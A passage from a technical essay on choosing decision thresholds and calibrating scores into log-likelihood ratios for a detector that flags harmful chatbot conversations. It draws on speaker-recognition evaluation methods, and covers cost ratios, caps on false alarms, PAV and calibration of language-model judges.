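An LLR of 2.30 corresponds to a raw score of (2.30 + 4.5)/3 = 2.27. Harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and harmful scores follow one centred on 3. About 1.2% of harmless scores are above 2.27 (the false-alarm rate), as are about 77% of harmful scores (the detection rate). Mathigon's *Likelihood Ratio Classification* gives the formulas for any distance between the two means.

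If a miss costs only 100 times as much as a false alarm, η is 6.91 and the raw threshold is 3.80. The false-alarm rate drops to 0.007% and the detection rate to 21%. These two thresholds nearly match NIST's. The table adds three other cost ratios at the same base rate.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Effective base rate | η | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision | Break-even posterior |
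|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 11.5 | 0.000005% | 1.0% | 67% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 6.91 | 0.007% | 21% | 2.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 4.61 | 0.12% | 49% | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 2.30 | 1.2% | 77% | 0.066% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.00 | 6.7% | 93% | 0.014% | 0.001% |

The first row corresponds to flagging every conversation that is more likely harmful than not, which is what a classifier does at the default probability threshold of 50%. At that threshold, this detector would catch 1% of harmful conversations.

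Precision is always higher than the break-even posterior because it averages over all flagged cases, and all but the weakest lie above the threshold. At a cost ratio of 10,000, a reviewer reads about 1,500 harmless conversations for each harmful one. This much reading is worthwhile because even the weakest flagged conversation has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being harmful, which is just enough to justify reading it, and the average flagged conversation has more than six times that chance. Precision far above the break-even level doesn't show that the threshold is right. With the same costs, a threshold of 6.91 would give a precision of 2.9%, nearly 300 times the break-even level, but would miss 79% of harmful conversations.

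If 100 of ten million conversations are harmful and a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, flagging nothing has a total cost of 1,000,000, in units of one false alarm. The correct threshold costs about 349,000, with 232,000 from misses and 117,000 from false alarms. A threshold of 6.91 costs about 790,000.

If a miss costs only 100, flagging nothing costs 10,000 and using the correct threshold costs 8,600, a saving of 14%. A threshold of 2.30 would now cost 119,000, about twelve times as much as having no detector. The same detector can therefore save a lot, save little, or do worse than no detector, depending on the error costs and on whether the threshold matches them.

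### What weights on error rates mean

Evaluations often report a weighted sum of the two error rates instead of a cost. NIST (2024) shows how the weights arise. When targets are rare enough that never flagging is cheaper than always flagging, dividing the average cost by the cost of never flagging, π × C_miss, gives

FNR + β × FPR, where β = (C_fa/C_miss) × (1 − π)/π

The weight β is e^η, so the threshold η is log β. At a cost ratio of 10,000 and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, β is 10, so the formula weights the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate.

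Giving the false-alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate treats one miss as 10,000 times as bad as one false alarm. This is because the two rates are shares of groups of very different sizes. In ten million conversations, one percentage point of the miss rate is one harmful conversation, while one percentage point of the false-alarm rate is about 100,000 harmless ones. The tenfold weight is spread over about 100,000 times as many conversations, so each false alarm gets about a ten-thousandth of the weight of each miss.

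To recover the cost ratio, divide the odds against a target by the weight:

C_miss/C_fa = (1 − π)/(π × β)

With β = 10, a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss if half of all cases are targets. The two errors are equally bad at a base rate of 1 in 11. At 1 in 1,000, a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1 in 100,000 it is about 10,000 times as bad. A weight published without a base rate therefore doesn't determine how bad one error is relative to the other. This also applies to the weighted error rates in Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini.

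Martin and Greenberg (2010), in *The NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, describe that year's new metric as giving more weight to false alarms than to misses. This is correct for the error rates, since β was 999, but the costs of the two errors were equal. The weight and the cost ratio differ even more in NIST's *DRAFT KWS16 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2016), which covers systems that find spoken words in recordings. A false alarm there costs a tenth of the value of a correct detection, and the assumed probability of a keyword is 1 in 10,000, so the weight on the false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 9,999, or about 1,000.

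Common metrics also imply cost ratios. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, treats the two errors as equally costly, so maximising it leads to the first row of the table. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of non-targets left unflagged. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* points out that this makes the cost of each error inversely proportional to the frequency of its class. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a developer who picks the threshold with the best balanced accuracy is in effect treating one miss as equal in cost to 99,999 false alarms, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 6.7%.

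### Capping the false-alarm rate

Many operators avoid stating costs by capping the false-alarm rate and then looking for the highest detection rate the cap allows. This Neyman–Pearson approach is standard in hypothesis testing, but according to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), researchers began to apply it to classification only in this century.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the best rule under a cap on the false-alarm rate also thresholds the likelihood ratio. To prove this, let rule A flag every case with a likelihood ratio of at least t, where t makes the false-alarm rate exactly equal to the cap. Let rule B be any other rule that respects the cap.

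1. Set aside the cases that both rules flag, since they add the same amount to both detection rates and to both false-alarm rates.
2. The cases that only A flags all have likelihood ratios of at least t. They therefore add at least t times as much to A's detection rate as to its false-alarm rate.
3. The cases that only B flags all have likelihood ratios below t, so they add at most t times as much to B's detection rate as to its false-alarm rate.
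4. B's false-alarm rate is no higher than A's, so the cases that only B flags add no more to the false-alarm rate than the cases that only A flags.

It follows that B gains no more detection from its own cases than A gains from its own, and B's detection rate cannot exceed A's. The cap works like a budget, and the likelihood ratio is the amount of detection that each unit of the budget buys. (If many cases share the same likelihood ratio, there may be no t that meets the cap exactly. The best rule then flags a random part of the cases at the threshold.)

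Since both approaches threshold the likelihood ratio, every cap corresponds to a cost ratio. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use this link to solve problems with caps by turning them into problems with costs. They add the cap to the quantity being minimised, multiplied by a penalty λ:

FNR + λ × (FPR − cap)

This is the weighted sum of error rates again, with λ in place of β. At the best threshold λ equals t, and the implied cost ratio is (1 − π)/(π × t). Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, finds the same ratio of densities when he works out how a small error in the threshold affects the accuracy in each class. It is also the slope of the ROC curve at the threshold. For the running example, at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the figures are:

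| Cap on the false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 12 | 8,400 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 118 | 850 |
| 0.01% | 24% | 778 | 130 |

Medical researchers often do the reverse and require a minimum detection rate. In the running example, requiring 95% detection gives a false-alarm rate of 8.8% and implies a cost ratio of about 154,000. The threshold is then an LLR of −0.43, so the operator would flag some conversations even though the evidence slightly suggests they are harmless.

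The usual argument for capping the false-alarm rate is that nobody can state the error costs. Huang gives the example of screening for disease, where a false alarm causes anxiety and pain that are hard to quantify precisely. A company would find it at least as hard to say how many wasted reviews equal one missed plan for an attack. A cap requires neither that figure nor the base rate. If the raw score rises with the likelihood ratio, a cap doesn't require calibration either, since the operator needs only a sample of harmless traffic and can set the threshold so that the share scoring above it stays within the cap.

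Capping an error rate also gives direct control over it. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that cost-based methods do not keep the capped rate below a chosen level, and that tuning them until the rate in a sample equals that level still leaves a considerable chance that the true rate is higher. Guaranteeing a cap from a finite sample is a separate statistical problem. Direct control matters most when review capacity is fixed. If a team can read 1,000 of ten million conversations, nearly all of those it reads will be harmless, so its capacity amounts to a cap of about 0.01% on the false-alarm rate. A threshold based on a cost ratio of 10,000 would send the team 117,000 conversations.

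A cap on reviews implies a cost ratio even if nobody states one. With a cap of 0.01%, the lowest-scoring flagged conversation has about a 1 in 130 chance of being harmful, so reviewing another 130 like it would find roughly one more harmful conversation. Stopping there treats a miss as about as bad as 130 wasted reviews. If the company believes a miss is as bad as 10,000 wasted reviews, it should hire more reviewers. Reviewer capacity is fixed on any given day, but somebody chose it, and the implied cost ratio shows whether that choice makes sense.

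The relative cost of a miss implied by a fixed cap on the false-alarm rate depends on the base rate and the detector. If the base rate falls tenfold and the cap stays at 0.1%, the implied cost of a miss rises from 850 false alarms to 8,500, even if the operator considers a miss no worse than before. Improving the detector can have a similar effect. If a better detector in the running example separates the two means by 4 instead of 3, its detection rate under a cap of 1% is 95% instead of 75%. But its weakest flag has a likelihood ratio of only 3.7, and the implied cost ratio is 27,000 instead of 8,400. An operator who was content with the old ratio should have used part of the improvement to reduce false alarms.

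The costs don't have to be precise either. In the running example, if the true cost ratio is 10,000, setting the threshold for 5,000 raises the total cost 6% above the minimum, and setting it for 20,000 raises it 8%. A tenfold error matters more, raising the total by 51% if the operator underestimates the ratio and by 111% if they overestimate it. It is therefore worth agreeing on the order of magnitude, but people who disagree by a factor of 1,000 will not find a threshold that suits them all. They may still agree on a review budget. In that case it makes sense to cap reviews at that budget, calculate the cost ratio the cap implies, and ask whether anyone would defend that ratio.

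### Several actions, several thresholds

Operators can usually do more than flag a case or leave it alone. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* gives the example of a doctor who reads a brain scan and can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. A company monitoring a chatbot might log a conversation so it can be searched later, send it to a human reviewer, block the user or report them to the authorities.

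The principle remains the same: choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Each action has one cost if the conversation is harmless and another if it is harmful, and its expected cost is a weighted average of the two. Stronger actions cost more when the conversation is harmless and less when it is harmful. It pays to move from action a to a stronger action b when

p/(1 − p) ≥ (extra cost of b if harmless) / (saving from b if harmful)

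The extra cost serves as C_fa and the saving as C_miss. Subtracting the log prior odds from the log of the right-hand side gives a Bayes threshold for each step.

The table shows this calculation for the running example, with invented costs in units of one human review. Logging a harmful conversation helps a little because investigators may find the record later. Review helps more, but some of the harm happens before the reviewer reads the conversation. The last two columns show how many conversations score at or above each threshold, out of ten million conversations of which 100 are harmful.

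| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Lowest probability of harm | Lowest LLR | Harmless conversations | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.01 | 9,000 | 0.001% | 0.0 | 668,000 | 93 |
| Review | 1 | 2,000 | 0.014% | 2.6 | 86,000 | 73 |
| Block | 100 | 500 | 6.2% | 8.8 | 47 | 8 |
| Report | 10,000 | 0 | 95% | 14.5 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

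This detector alone would almost never justify a report, since only about one in 2,300 harmful conversations reaches the required LLR of 14.5. The remaining evidence has to come from elsewhere, normally the reviewer. For a conversation that barely qualifies for blocking, the reviewer's reading must contribute a further likelihood ratio of 300 before a report is justified.

An action can also turn out never to be the best choice. If logging a harmless conversation cost 0.2 instead of 0.01, logging would become better than doing nothing only at odds of 1 to 5,000. Review already has the lowest expected cost from odds of 1 to 8,000, so the company should never log without reviewing. When this happens, the calculated thresholds come out in the wrong order.

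Changing the base rate shifts every threshold in the table by the same amount, because the differences between thresholds depend only on the costs. If harmful conversations become ten times rarer, each threshold rises by 2.3.

Using more thresholds requires better calibration. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that with a single, fixed cost ratio, a score only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. A company that only sends conversations to reviewers can therefore tolerate an LLR of 12 that should have been 9. If it also blocks and reports users, it needs accurate LLRs from 0 to 14.5, and near 14.5 it will have hardly any harmless examples to check them with.

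## Converting raw scores into log-likelihood ratios

The formula 3s − 4.5 in the running example follows from two known bell curves. The developer of a real detector knows neither distribution and has to estimate the conversion from a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases not used to train the detector. A detector usually separates its training cases better than new ones, so a conversion fitted to the training cases would exaggerate the evidence.

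Converting a score into a log-likelihood ratio cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing. According to the *Tutorial on logistic-regression calibration and fusion*, a score in forensic comparison has to reflect both how similar two samples are and how typical they are of the relevant population. Different people's voices can sound alike if they have very common features.

### A straight line fitted by logistic regression

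The simplest conversion is an affine map, a straight line with slope A and offset B:

LLR = A·s + B

The offset B corrects scores that are all too high or all too low, and the slope A corrects scores that are too far apart or too close together. If a detector's scores are twice the true LLRs, the correct values are A = 0.5 and B = 0. If a classifier was trained on one target for every ten non-targets and is otherwise well calibrated, A = 1 and B = 2.3 convert its log-odds into LLRs.

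Speaker-recognition engineers usually find A and B by prior-weighted logistic regression, the baseline method of Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*. The developer first chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for the targets, and τ = log[w/(1 − w)] is the same weight in log-odds. With T targets and N non-targets in the calibration set, the fit minimises

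(w/T) × Σ log(1 + e^−(LLR + τ)) over the targets + ((1 − w)/N) × Σ log(1 + e^(LLR + τ)) over the non-targets

LLR + τ is the log posterior odds at a base rate of w, so this loss is cross-entropy with the two classes reweighted. Dividing by T and N removes the effect of the calibration set's class proportions, so the output is an LLR whatever those proportions were.

If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same standard deviation σ, no search is necessary. Morrison, in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* (2024), gives the solution for target mean m₁ and non-target mean m₀:

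A = (m₁ − m₀)/σ², B = −A × (m₁ + m₀)/2

With means of 3 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the line is 3s − 13.5. The running example has the same scores moved down by 3, so the slope is still 3 but the offset is −4.5. Morrison notes that practitioners usually prefer logistic regression to this formula because it works better when the scores are not bell-shaped. However, in simulations by Kiffel, logistic regression recovered the true LLRs for bell-shaped scores but fitted skewed ones poorly.

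Machine-learning engineers use almost the same procedure under the name Platt scaling. They fit the line without reweighting the classes, which amounts to setting w to the share of targets in the calibration set, and they read the result as a probability. Subtracting log(T/N) from the log-odds of that result gives an LLR. When the detector already outputs a probability, the input to the line should be the log-odds of that probability. A straight line fitted to the probability itself could never produce an LLR above A + B, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

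Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive constant and has no offset. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that it can't calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, because the scaling leaves positive log-odds positive. On school science questions, Gemma3-1B had an average gap of 0.69 between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 0.26 and Platt scaling to 0.03.

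Beta calibration is slightly more flexible. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses it on the combined verdicts of language-model judges, with the formula

log-odds = a × log p + b × log(1 − p) + c

Platt scaling is the special case b = −a. Separate slopes allow different corrections for confident high and confident low probabilities. Developers can also add terms for the conditions of a case. Brümmer and de Villiers include measures of recording quality in their software, and developers of a monitor could likewise add conversation length, so that short and long conversations get different offsets.

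A line has only two parameters, so fitting it takes relatively few targets, and it preserves the ranking as long as A is positive. But if the true relation between score and LLR is curved, the line will be wrong over part of the range even with unlimited data.

### Pool adjacent violators

The pool adjacent violators algorithm (PAV), also known as isotonic regression, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower LLR. It takes a list of labelled scores in ascending order and returns an LLR for each score. The table shows ten invented cases, four harmful and six harmless.

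| Score | Case | Starting value | Value after pooling | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | harmless | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| −0.1 | harmless | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0.4 | harmful | 1 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | harmless | 0 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 1.3 | harmful | 1 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 1.6 | harmless | 0 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 2.0 | harmless | 0 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | harmful | 1 | 1/2 | 0.41 |
| 2.9 | harmless | 0 | 1/2 | 0.41 |
| 3.6 | harmful | 1 | 1 | +∞ |

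Each harmful case starts with a value of 1 and each harmless case with a value of 0. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two into a block and replaces both values with their average.

1. The case at 0.4 has a value of 1 and the next one, at 0.9, has 0. They become a block with a value of 1/2.
2. The cases at 1.3 and 1.6 also form a block at 1/2. The case at 2.0 has a value of 0, so it joins them and lowers the block to 1/3.
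3. The block at 1/2 now comes before the block at 1/3, which is again the wrong order. Merging them gives five cases, two of them harmful, with a value of 2/5.
4. The cases at 2.5 and 2.9 form a block at 1/2. The values now rise from 0 to 2/5, 1/2 and 1, and the algorithm stops.

Each value is the proportion p of harmful cases in its block. To convert it to an LLR, subtract the log-odds of the calibration set:

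LLR = log[p/(1 − p)] − log(T/N)

In the block at 1/2 the odds are 1, and the whole set has odds of 4/6, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the LLR is 0.41. Counting gives the same ratio, because the block holds a quarter of the harmful cases and a sixth of the harmless ones. The infinite values at the ends reflect the small sample and need separate treatment. A new score between two old ones gets an interpolated LLR, so a score of 2.3, for example, gets 0.24.

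The developer does not have to choose a weight w. Brümmer and du Preez (2013) prove in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* that PAV gives the best result on the calibration set of any conversion that keeps the order, for every proper scoring rule and every base rate at once. The base rate does not affect the LLRs because counting each target several times multiplies the odds in every block by the same factor. The blocks stay in the same order, and subtracting the log prior odds removes the factor from the LLRs.

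The same ten cases give an ROC curve. Lowering the threshold one case at a time moves the operating point up by 1/4 for each harmful case and to the right by 1/6 for each harmless one. A string stretched over the top of this staircase touches it at the following points (false-alarm rate first) and traces its upper convex hull:

| Stretch of the hull | Slope | Scores in the block |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1/4) | ∞ | 3.6 |
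| (0, 1/4) to (1/6, 1/2) | 1.5 | 2.5 and 2.9 |
| (1/6, 1/2) to (2/3, 1) | 1 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| (2/3, 1) to (1, 1) | 0 | −0.8 and −0.1 |

The slopes of the ROC convex hull are always the likelihood ratios that the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) assigns to its blocks of scores, as Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007) showed in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*. Since the slope of an ROC curve is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, PAV in effect replaces a bumpy curve with the nearest one above it whose slope never increases from left to right, and uses the new slopes as likelihood ratios. Lim and Won (2012), in *ROC Convex Hull and Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, justify this statistically by showing that, among all curves of that shape, the hull makes the observed data most probable.

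*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the ROC curve after the conversion is the convex hull of the original curve. In the example, the AUROC therefore rises from 0.67 to 0.77. Most of that rise comes from turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties, and it shows how closely PAV fits the noise in a small sample. Brümmer and de Villiers found that a fitted line usually did better than PAV on new data.

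PAV also gives every score in a block the same LLR, so no LLR threshold can separate them. In the example, this affects all scores from 0.4 to 2.0. Brümmer and du Preez reply that adding an arbitrarily small slope to the flat stretches would restore the order with almost no downside. For their own speaker-recognition systems, they still chose smooth parametric conversions and kept PAV as a benchmark.

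### Modelling the two score distributions

A generative method fits one distribution to the scores of the targets and another to those of the non-targets, and calculates the LLR from the two densities. For bell curves, the developer only has to calculate a mean and a standard deviation for each class:

LLR = log(σ₀/σ₁) + (s − m₀)²/2σ₀² − (s − m₁)²/2σ₁²

If the standard deviations are equal, the squared terms in s cancel and the formula reduces to a straight line. Otherwise it is a parabola. Brümmer and de Villiers illustrate their software with simulated non-targets that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and targets that have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The formula then gives

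LLR = 0.375s² + 0.75s − 1.82

The LLR has a minimum of −2.2 at a score of −1 and rises as the score falls further. A score of −5 gets an LLR of 3.8, the same as a score of 3. In ten million harmless conversations, about 3,000 would have scores low enough to get a positive LLR, which would count as evidence of harm.

When the targets have the smaller spread, the parabola opens downward instead, so the highest scores get lower LLRs than moderately high ones. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for the targets and 1 for the non-targets, and the same means as before, the LLR peaks at 6.7 at a score of 4 and falls to 0.7 at a score of 6. An operator whose Bayes threshold was 6.9 would never flag anything.

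The reversal is correct if the scores follow these curves, as the blood-sugar values do in the medical example. More often, the developer has measured the two spreads near the middle of the distributions, where most cases lie, and the formula extrapolates them into tails with hardly any data. A low score from a sensibly designed detector is unlikely to be evidence of harm, so a turning point within the working range is a reason to distrust the fit.

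Heavier-tailed distributions assign more probability to extreme scores. Student's t-distribution adds a parameter for the thickness of the tails, and the normal-inverse-Gaussian distribution adds another for skewness. Developers can also use kernel density estimation to smooth the observed scores without assuming a formula for their distribution, but Morrison warns that the ratio of two smoothed curves may rise and fall repeatedly.

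Morrison's own method uses the fact that, when calibrated LLRs are bell-shaped, their variance determines both distributions. The method first calibrates the scores provisionally, for instance by logistic regression, and calculates their log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr). It then finds the pair of calibrated bell curves with the same Cllr. A Cllr of 0.24 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3, as in the running example. Finally, it maps the scores, ignoring their labels, so that their overall distribution matches the mixture of those two curves. This mapping never reverses the order of scores. In Morrison's tests on simulated and real data, the method's output was better calibrated than that of logistic regression and had about as good a Cllr. For rare events, the method still assumes that the bell shape extends into the far tail.

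### Choosing where the line should be right

Any real detector's scores bend somewhat, so a straight-line conversion has to be wrong somewhere, and the training objective determines where. The simulated scores in the parabola example show how large the effect can be. van Leeuwen and Brümmer fit a line by assuming that both classes share one variance, with a weight w on the targets. The fitted variance is then w times the targets' variance plus 1 − w times the non-targets'. With unlimited data, two choices of w give these LLRs:

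| Raw score | True LLR | Line with w = 0.5 | Line with w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −4.5 |
| 2.46 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 3.93 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

The equally weighted line is almost exact for a typical harmless conversation but badly wrong for high scores. An operator with a Bayes threshold of 6.9 who used this line would flag only scores above 7.3 and detect 1.7% of harmful conversations, whereas the correct raw threshold of 3.93 would detect 32%. The second line overstates how harmless ordinary conversations are, but this doesn't affect the operator's decisions, because LLRs of −1.8 and −4.5 are both far below 6.9.

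Brümmer and Doddington generalise this choice. They show that minimising any proper scoring rule is the same as minimising an average cost over many imagined applications, each with its own Bayes threshold t:

∫ Ω(t) × (1 + e^−t) × [FNR(t) + e^t × FPR(t)] dt

The square bracket contains the weighted sum of error rates from the previous section. The factor 1 + e^−t is close to 1 at high thresholds, and Ω(t) is the weight the developer gives each threshold. If all the weight were at one threshold, training on this objective would make the line accurate only there. Spreading the weight over a range of thresholds makes the line a compromise among them.

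For practical use, they give Ω three parameters. Two of them, α and β, control how quickly the weight falls off towards low and high thresholds respectively. The third, τ, is the log-odds of the target weight w, and making it more negative moves the emphasis towards higher thresholds. Leaving out a constant factor, the formula simplifies to

Ω(t) ∝ e^(αt) × (1 + e^(t+τ))^(1−α−β) / (1 + e^t)

Several familiar scoring rules belong to this family. In the table, q is the target probability computed from the LLR at base rate w, and constant factors are again omitted.

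| Rule | α, β | Penalty for a target | Penalty for a non-target | Main weight when τ is strongly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | ½, ½ | √[(1 − q)/q] | √[q/(1 − q)] | around 0, whatever τ is |
| Logarithmic | 1, 1 | −log q | −log(1 − q) | spread between 0 and −τ |
| Asymmetric | 2, 1 | 1 − q | −log(1 − q) − q | near −τ |
| Brier | 2, 2 | (1 − q)² | q² | near −τ |

Logistic regression uses the logarithmic rule. Suppose a developer who cares about a threshold of 6.9 sets w to 0.001, so that −τ is 6.9. Logistic regression then gives the threshold of 6.9 only about half as much weight as a threshold of 2.3, while the asymmetric rule gives it about 28 times as much. Reweighting the classes in logistic regression therefore shifts the emphasis only part of the way toward the intended threshold and spreads it over a wider range of thresholds.

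To test whether this matters, Brümmer and Doddington fitted lines to the scores of one speaker recognition system, using different rules and values of τ. They calibrated on about 120 million scores from 2,019 speakers in NIST's earlier evaluations and tested on about 80 million trials from the 2012 evaluation. NIST's criterion that year averaged FNR + e^t × FPR at thresholds t of 4.59 and 6.91, so a system that never accepted anyone would score 1. These thresholds are almost the same as those in the running example when one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 1,000 or 100 false alarms.

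Both rules with α = 2 reached lower minimum costs than logistic regression, and their costs stayed near the minimum over a wider range of τ, so a developer would not have to choose τ as precisely. Brümmer and Doddington also compared the fitted lines with PAV, applied to the test data as an ideal reference. The logistic line was closer to PAV at low thresholds, and the Brier line was closer around 4.59 and 6.91.

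The boosting rule failed, with a cost of 0.65, which Brümmer and Doddington attribute to its sensitivity to outliers. A non-target with log posterior odds of 10 incurs a penalty of about 148 under the boosting rule, compared with 10 under the logarithmic rule and 1 under the Brier rule. A few odd recordings or mislabelled cases can therefore determine the whole fit.

They caution that rules with α above 1 may not be better for small calibration sets, other recognisers or other thresholds. Small calibration sets are the most serious concern for anyone monitoring rare harms, who may have a few hundred targets. With a rule that concentrates on high thresholds, the calibration depends mostly on the few cases near them, whereas the logarithmic rule uses more of the data and is less likely to overfit. A developer with few targets might reasonably keep logistic regression, set w to the effective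 base rate, and compare the result with the Brier rule on held-out data. In the running example, with a cost ratio of 10,000, w is 0.09. Using the raw base rate of 0.00001 instead would spread the emphasis up to a threshold of 11.5, far above the operator's threshold of 2.3.

### Curved conversions in the same evaluation

A non-linear conversion may not need such tuning. In *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen (2014) tested this on scores from male speakers, using 42 million for calibration and about 9 million for testing. Only about one score in a thousand came from a target. They measured the cost of decisions over a wide range of effective base rates.

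The straight lines did well near the base rate that matched their weight w and worse elsewhere, whether the fit used logistic regression or bell curves with a shared variance. Bell curves with separate variances did well over a wider range of base rates without any weighting. The normal-inverse-Gaussian distribution did best of the generative fits. Student's t-distribution, despite its extra parameter, did worse than the plain bell curve at the lowest base rates. Brümmer and colleagues suspect the scores were skewed. The t-distribution is symmetric, so it could fit one long tail only by thickening both.

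They hesitated to recommend the best-performing method before trying it on other data. Its formula requires slow and delicate calculations, and standard optimisers got stuck before reaching the solution. The scores had also shifted slightly between the calibration and test recordings, so small differences between methods are hard to interpret.

PAV was very good everywhere except at the lowest base rates, where they think there were too few false alarms to learn from. Those base rates are the ones that matter for rare events, and PAV did less well there even with 42 million scores. But in the earlier experiment, Brümmer and Doddington also fitted PAV to the calibration data and interpolated it for the test trials, and the cost was very close to that of their best lines. Both experiments had tens of thousands of targets or more, so neither shows that a curved conversion is safe with a few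 hundred.

### Language-model judges with only a few distinct scores

A language-model judge that outputs only yes or no has two possible LLRs. If it outputs yes for 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, a yes has an LLR of 4.5, as before, and a no has an LLR of log(0.10/0.99) = −2.3. Li's default method for combining judges gives both answers the same strength, based on the judge's overall accuracy. This suits Li's task of choosing the better of two responses in random order, but a monitor needs the two error rates separately.

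Asking the judge for a number helps less than one might expect. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. Ratings of other models' work can be just as uneven. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models rated most mathematical solutions near 10 on a 1-to-10 scale, while two of OpenAI's open-weight models used much of the scale.

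A developer can convert a rating into a log-likelihood ratio after counting how often each class receives it. The table shows how a hypothetical judge rated 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Harmful | Harmless | Likelihood ratio | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8,000 | 0.025 | −3.7 |
| 2 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.33 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 130 | 400 | 3.25 | 1.2 |
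| 4 | 300 | 80 | 37.5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 500 | 20 | 250 | 5.5 |

Five ratings give five LLRs. Every Bayes threshold between 3.6 and 5.5 leads to the same decisions, and at a threshold of 6.9 the judge can't justify a flag on its own. An operator who can afford a false-alarm rate of 0.5% has to choose between 0.2%, by flagging only fives, and 1%, by flagging fours as well. (Flagging a random part of the fours would fill the gap, at the price of treating identical evidence differently.)

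Fitting methods treat such scores differently. PAV keeps or merges the existing levels, while a line with a positive slope keeps them all but assumes they are evenly spaced on whatever scale the developer uses. Shen compared the two on the stated confidence of eleven small models on two question sets. Isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 levels to about 5, and in the worst cases to a single level, which carries no evidence. Platt scaling kept every level. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to match a model jury's five-point scores to those of human experts. This raised the jury's scores but left the maximum at 5, so it also compressed them.

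The usual measure in this literature is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy within groups of similarly confident answers. Conversion greatly reduces it, though studies disagree about the best method. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that isotonic regression lowered it from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032 in four models. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports lower errors after Platt scaling (0.008–0.036) than after isotonic regression (0.054–0.078) in four comparisons. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence after isotonic regression was competitive with a linear probe.

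We can learn little about rare harms from these figures, because they concern models' confidence in their own answers, where neither class is rare. Like other calibration metrics, they also don't measure discrimination. Gemma3-1B had an error of only 0.03 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Li's procedure also clips probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. This is harmless and numerically convenient in a test with equal classes, but it limits every LLR to between −6.9 and 6.9.

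A finer score is often available from the same judge at little extra cost. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every possible digit, and reading only the digits it chose discards the rest. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the point formally: two judgements with different probabilities can have the same most likely rating, yet different average ratings. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, calculate such an average from the digit probabilities:

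Σ 10d × P(first digit = d) + Σ d × P(second digit = d)

On four classification tasks, the tested model stated at most 12 distinct confidence values, while the averages took at least 630. On one task, keeping the accepted answers at least 98% accurate meant rejecting 39.7% of answers with the stated values, because the next lower threshold fell just short, but only 28.1% with the averages. The extra levels also carried some information, as the average AUROC over the four tasks rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), adding probability-based scores to judges' plain ratings raised the mean rank correlation from 0.26 to 0.37. The averages still need calibration, since they are no closer to LLRs than the stated values were.

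This requires access to token probabilities, which some providers withhold. A company that monitors its own model with its own judge has them. Others can ask the judge several times and average the answers. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, this cost 6.8 times as much as a plain classification, compared with 1.7 times for the digit method. Repetition also shows how noisy a rating is. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that one rating in five, and often more, differed from the judge's most frequent rating of the same response. Those with access to the judge's activations can instead train a linear probe on them, as in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). The probe gives a continuous estimate of whether the judge's verdict is correct.

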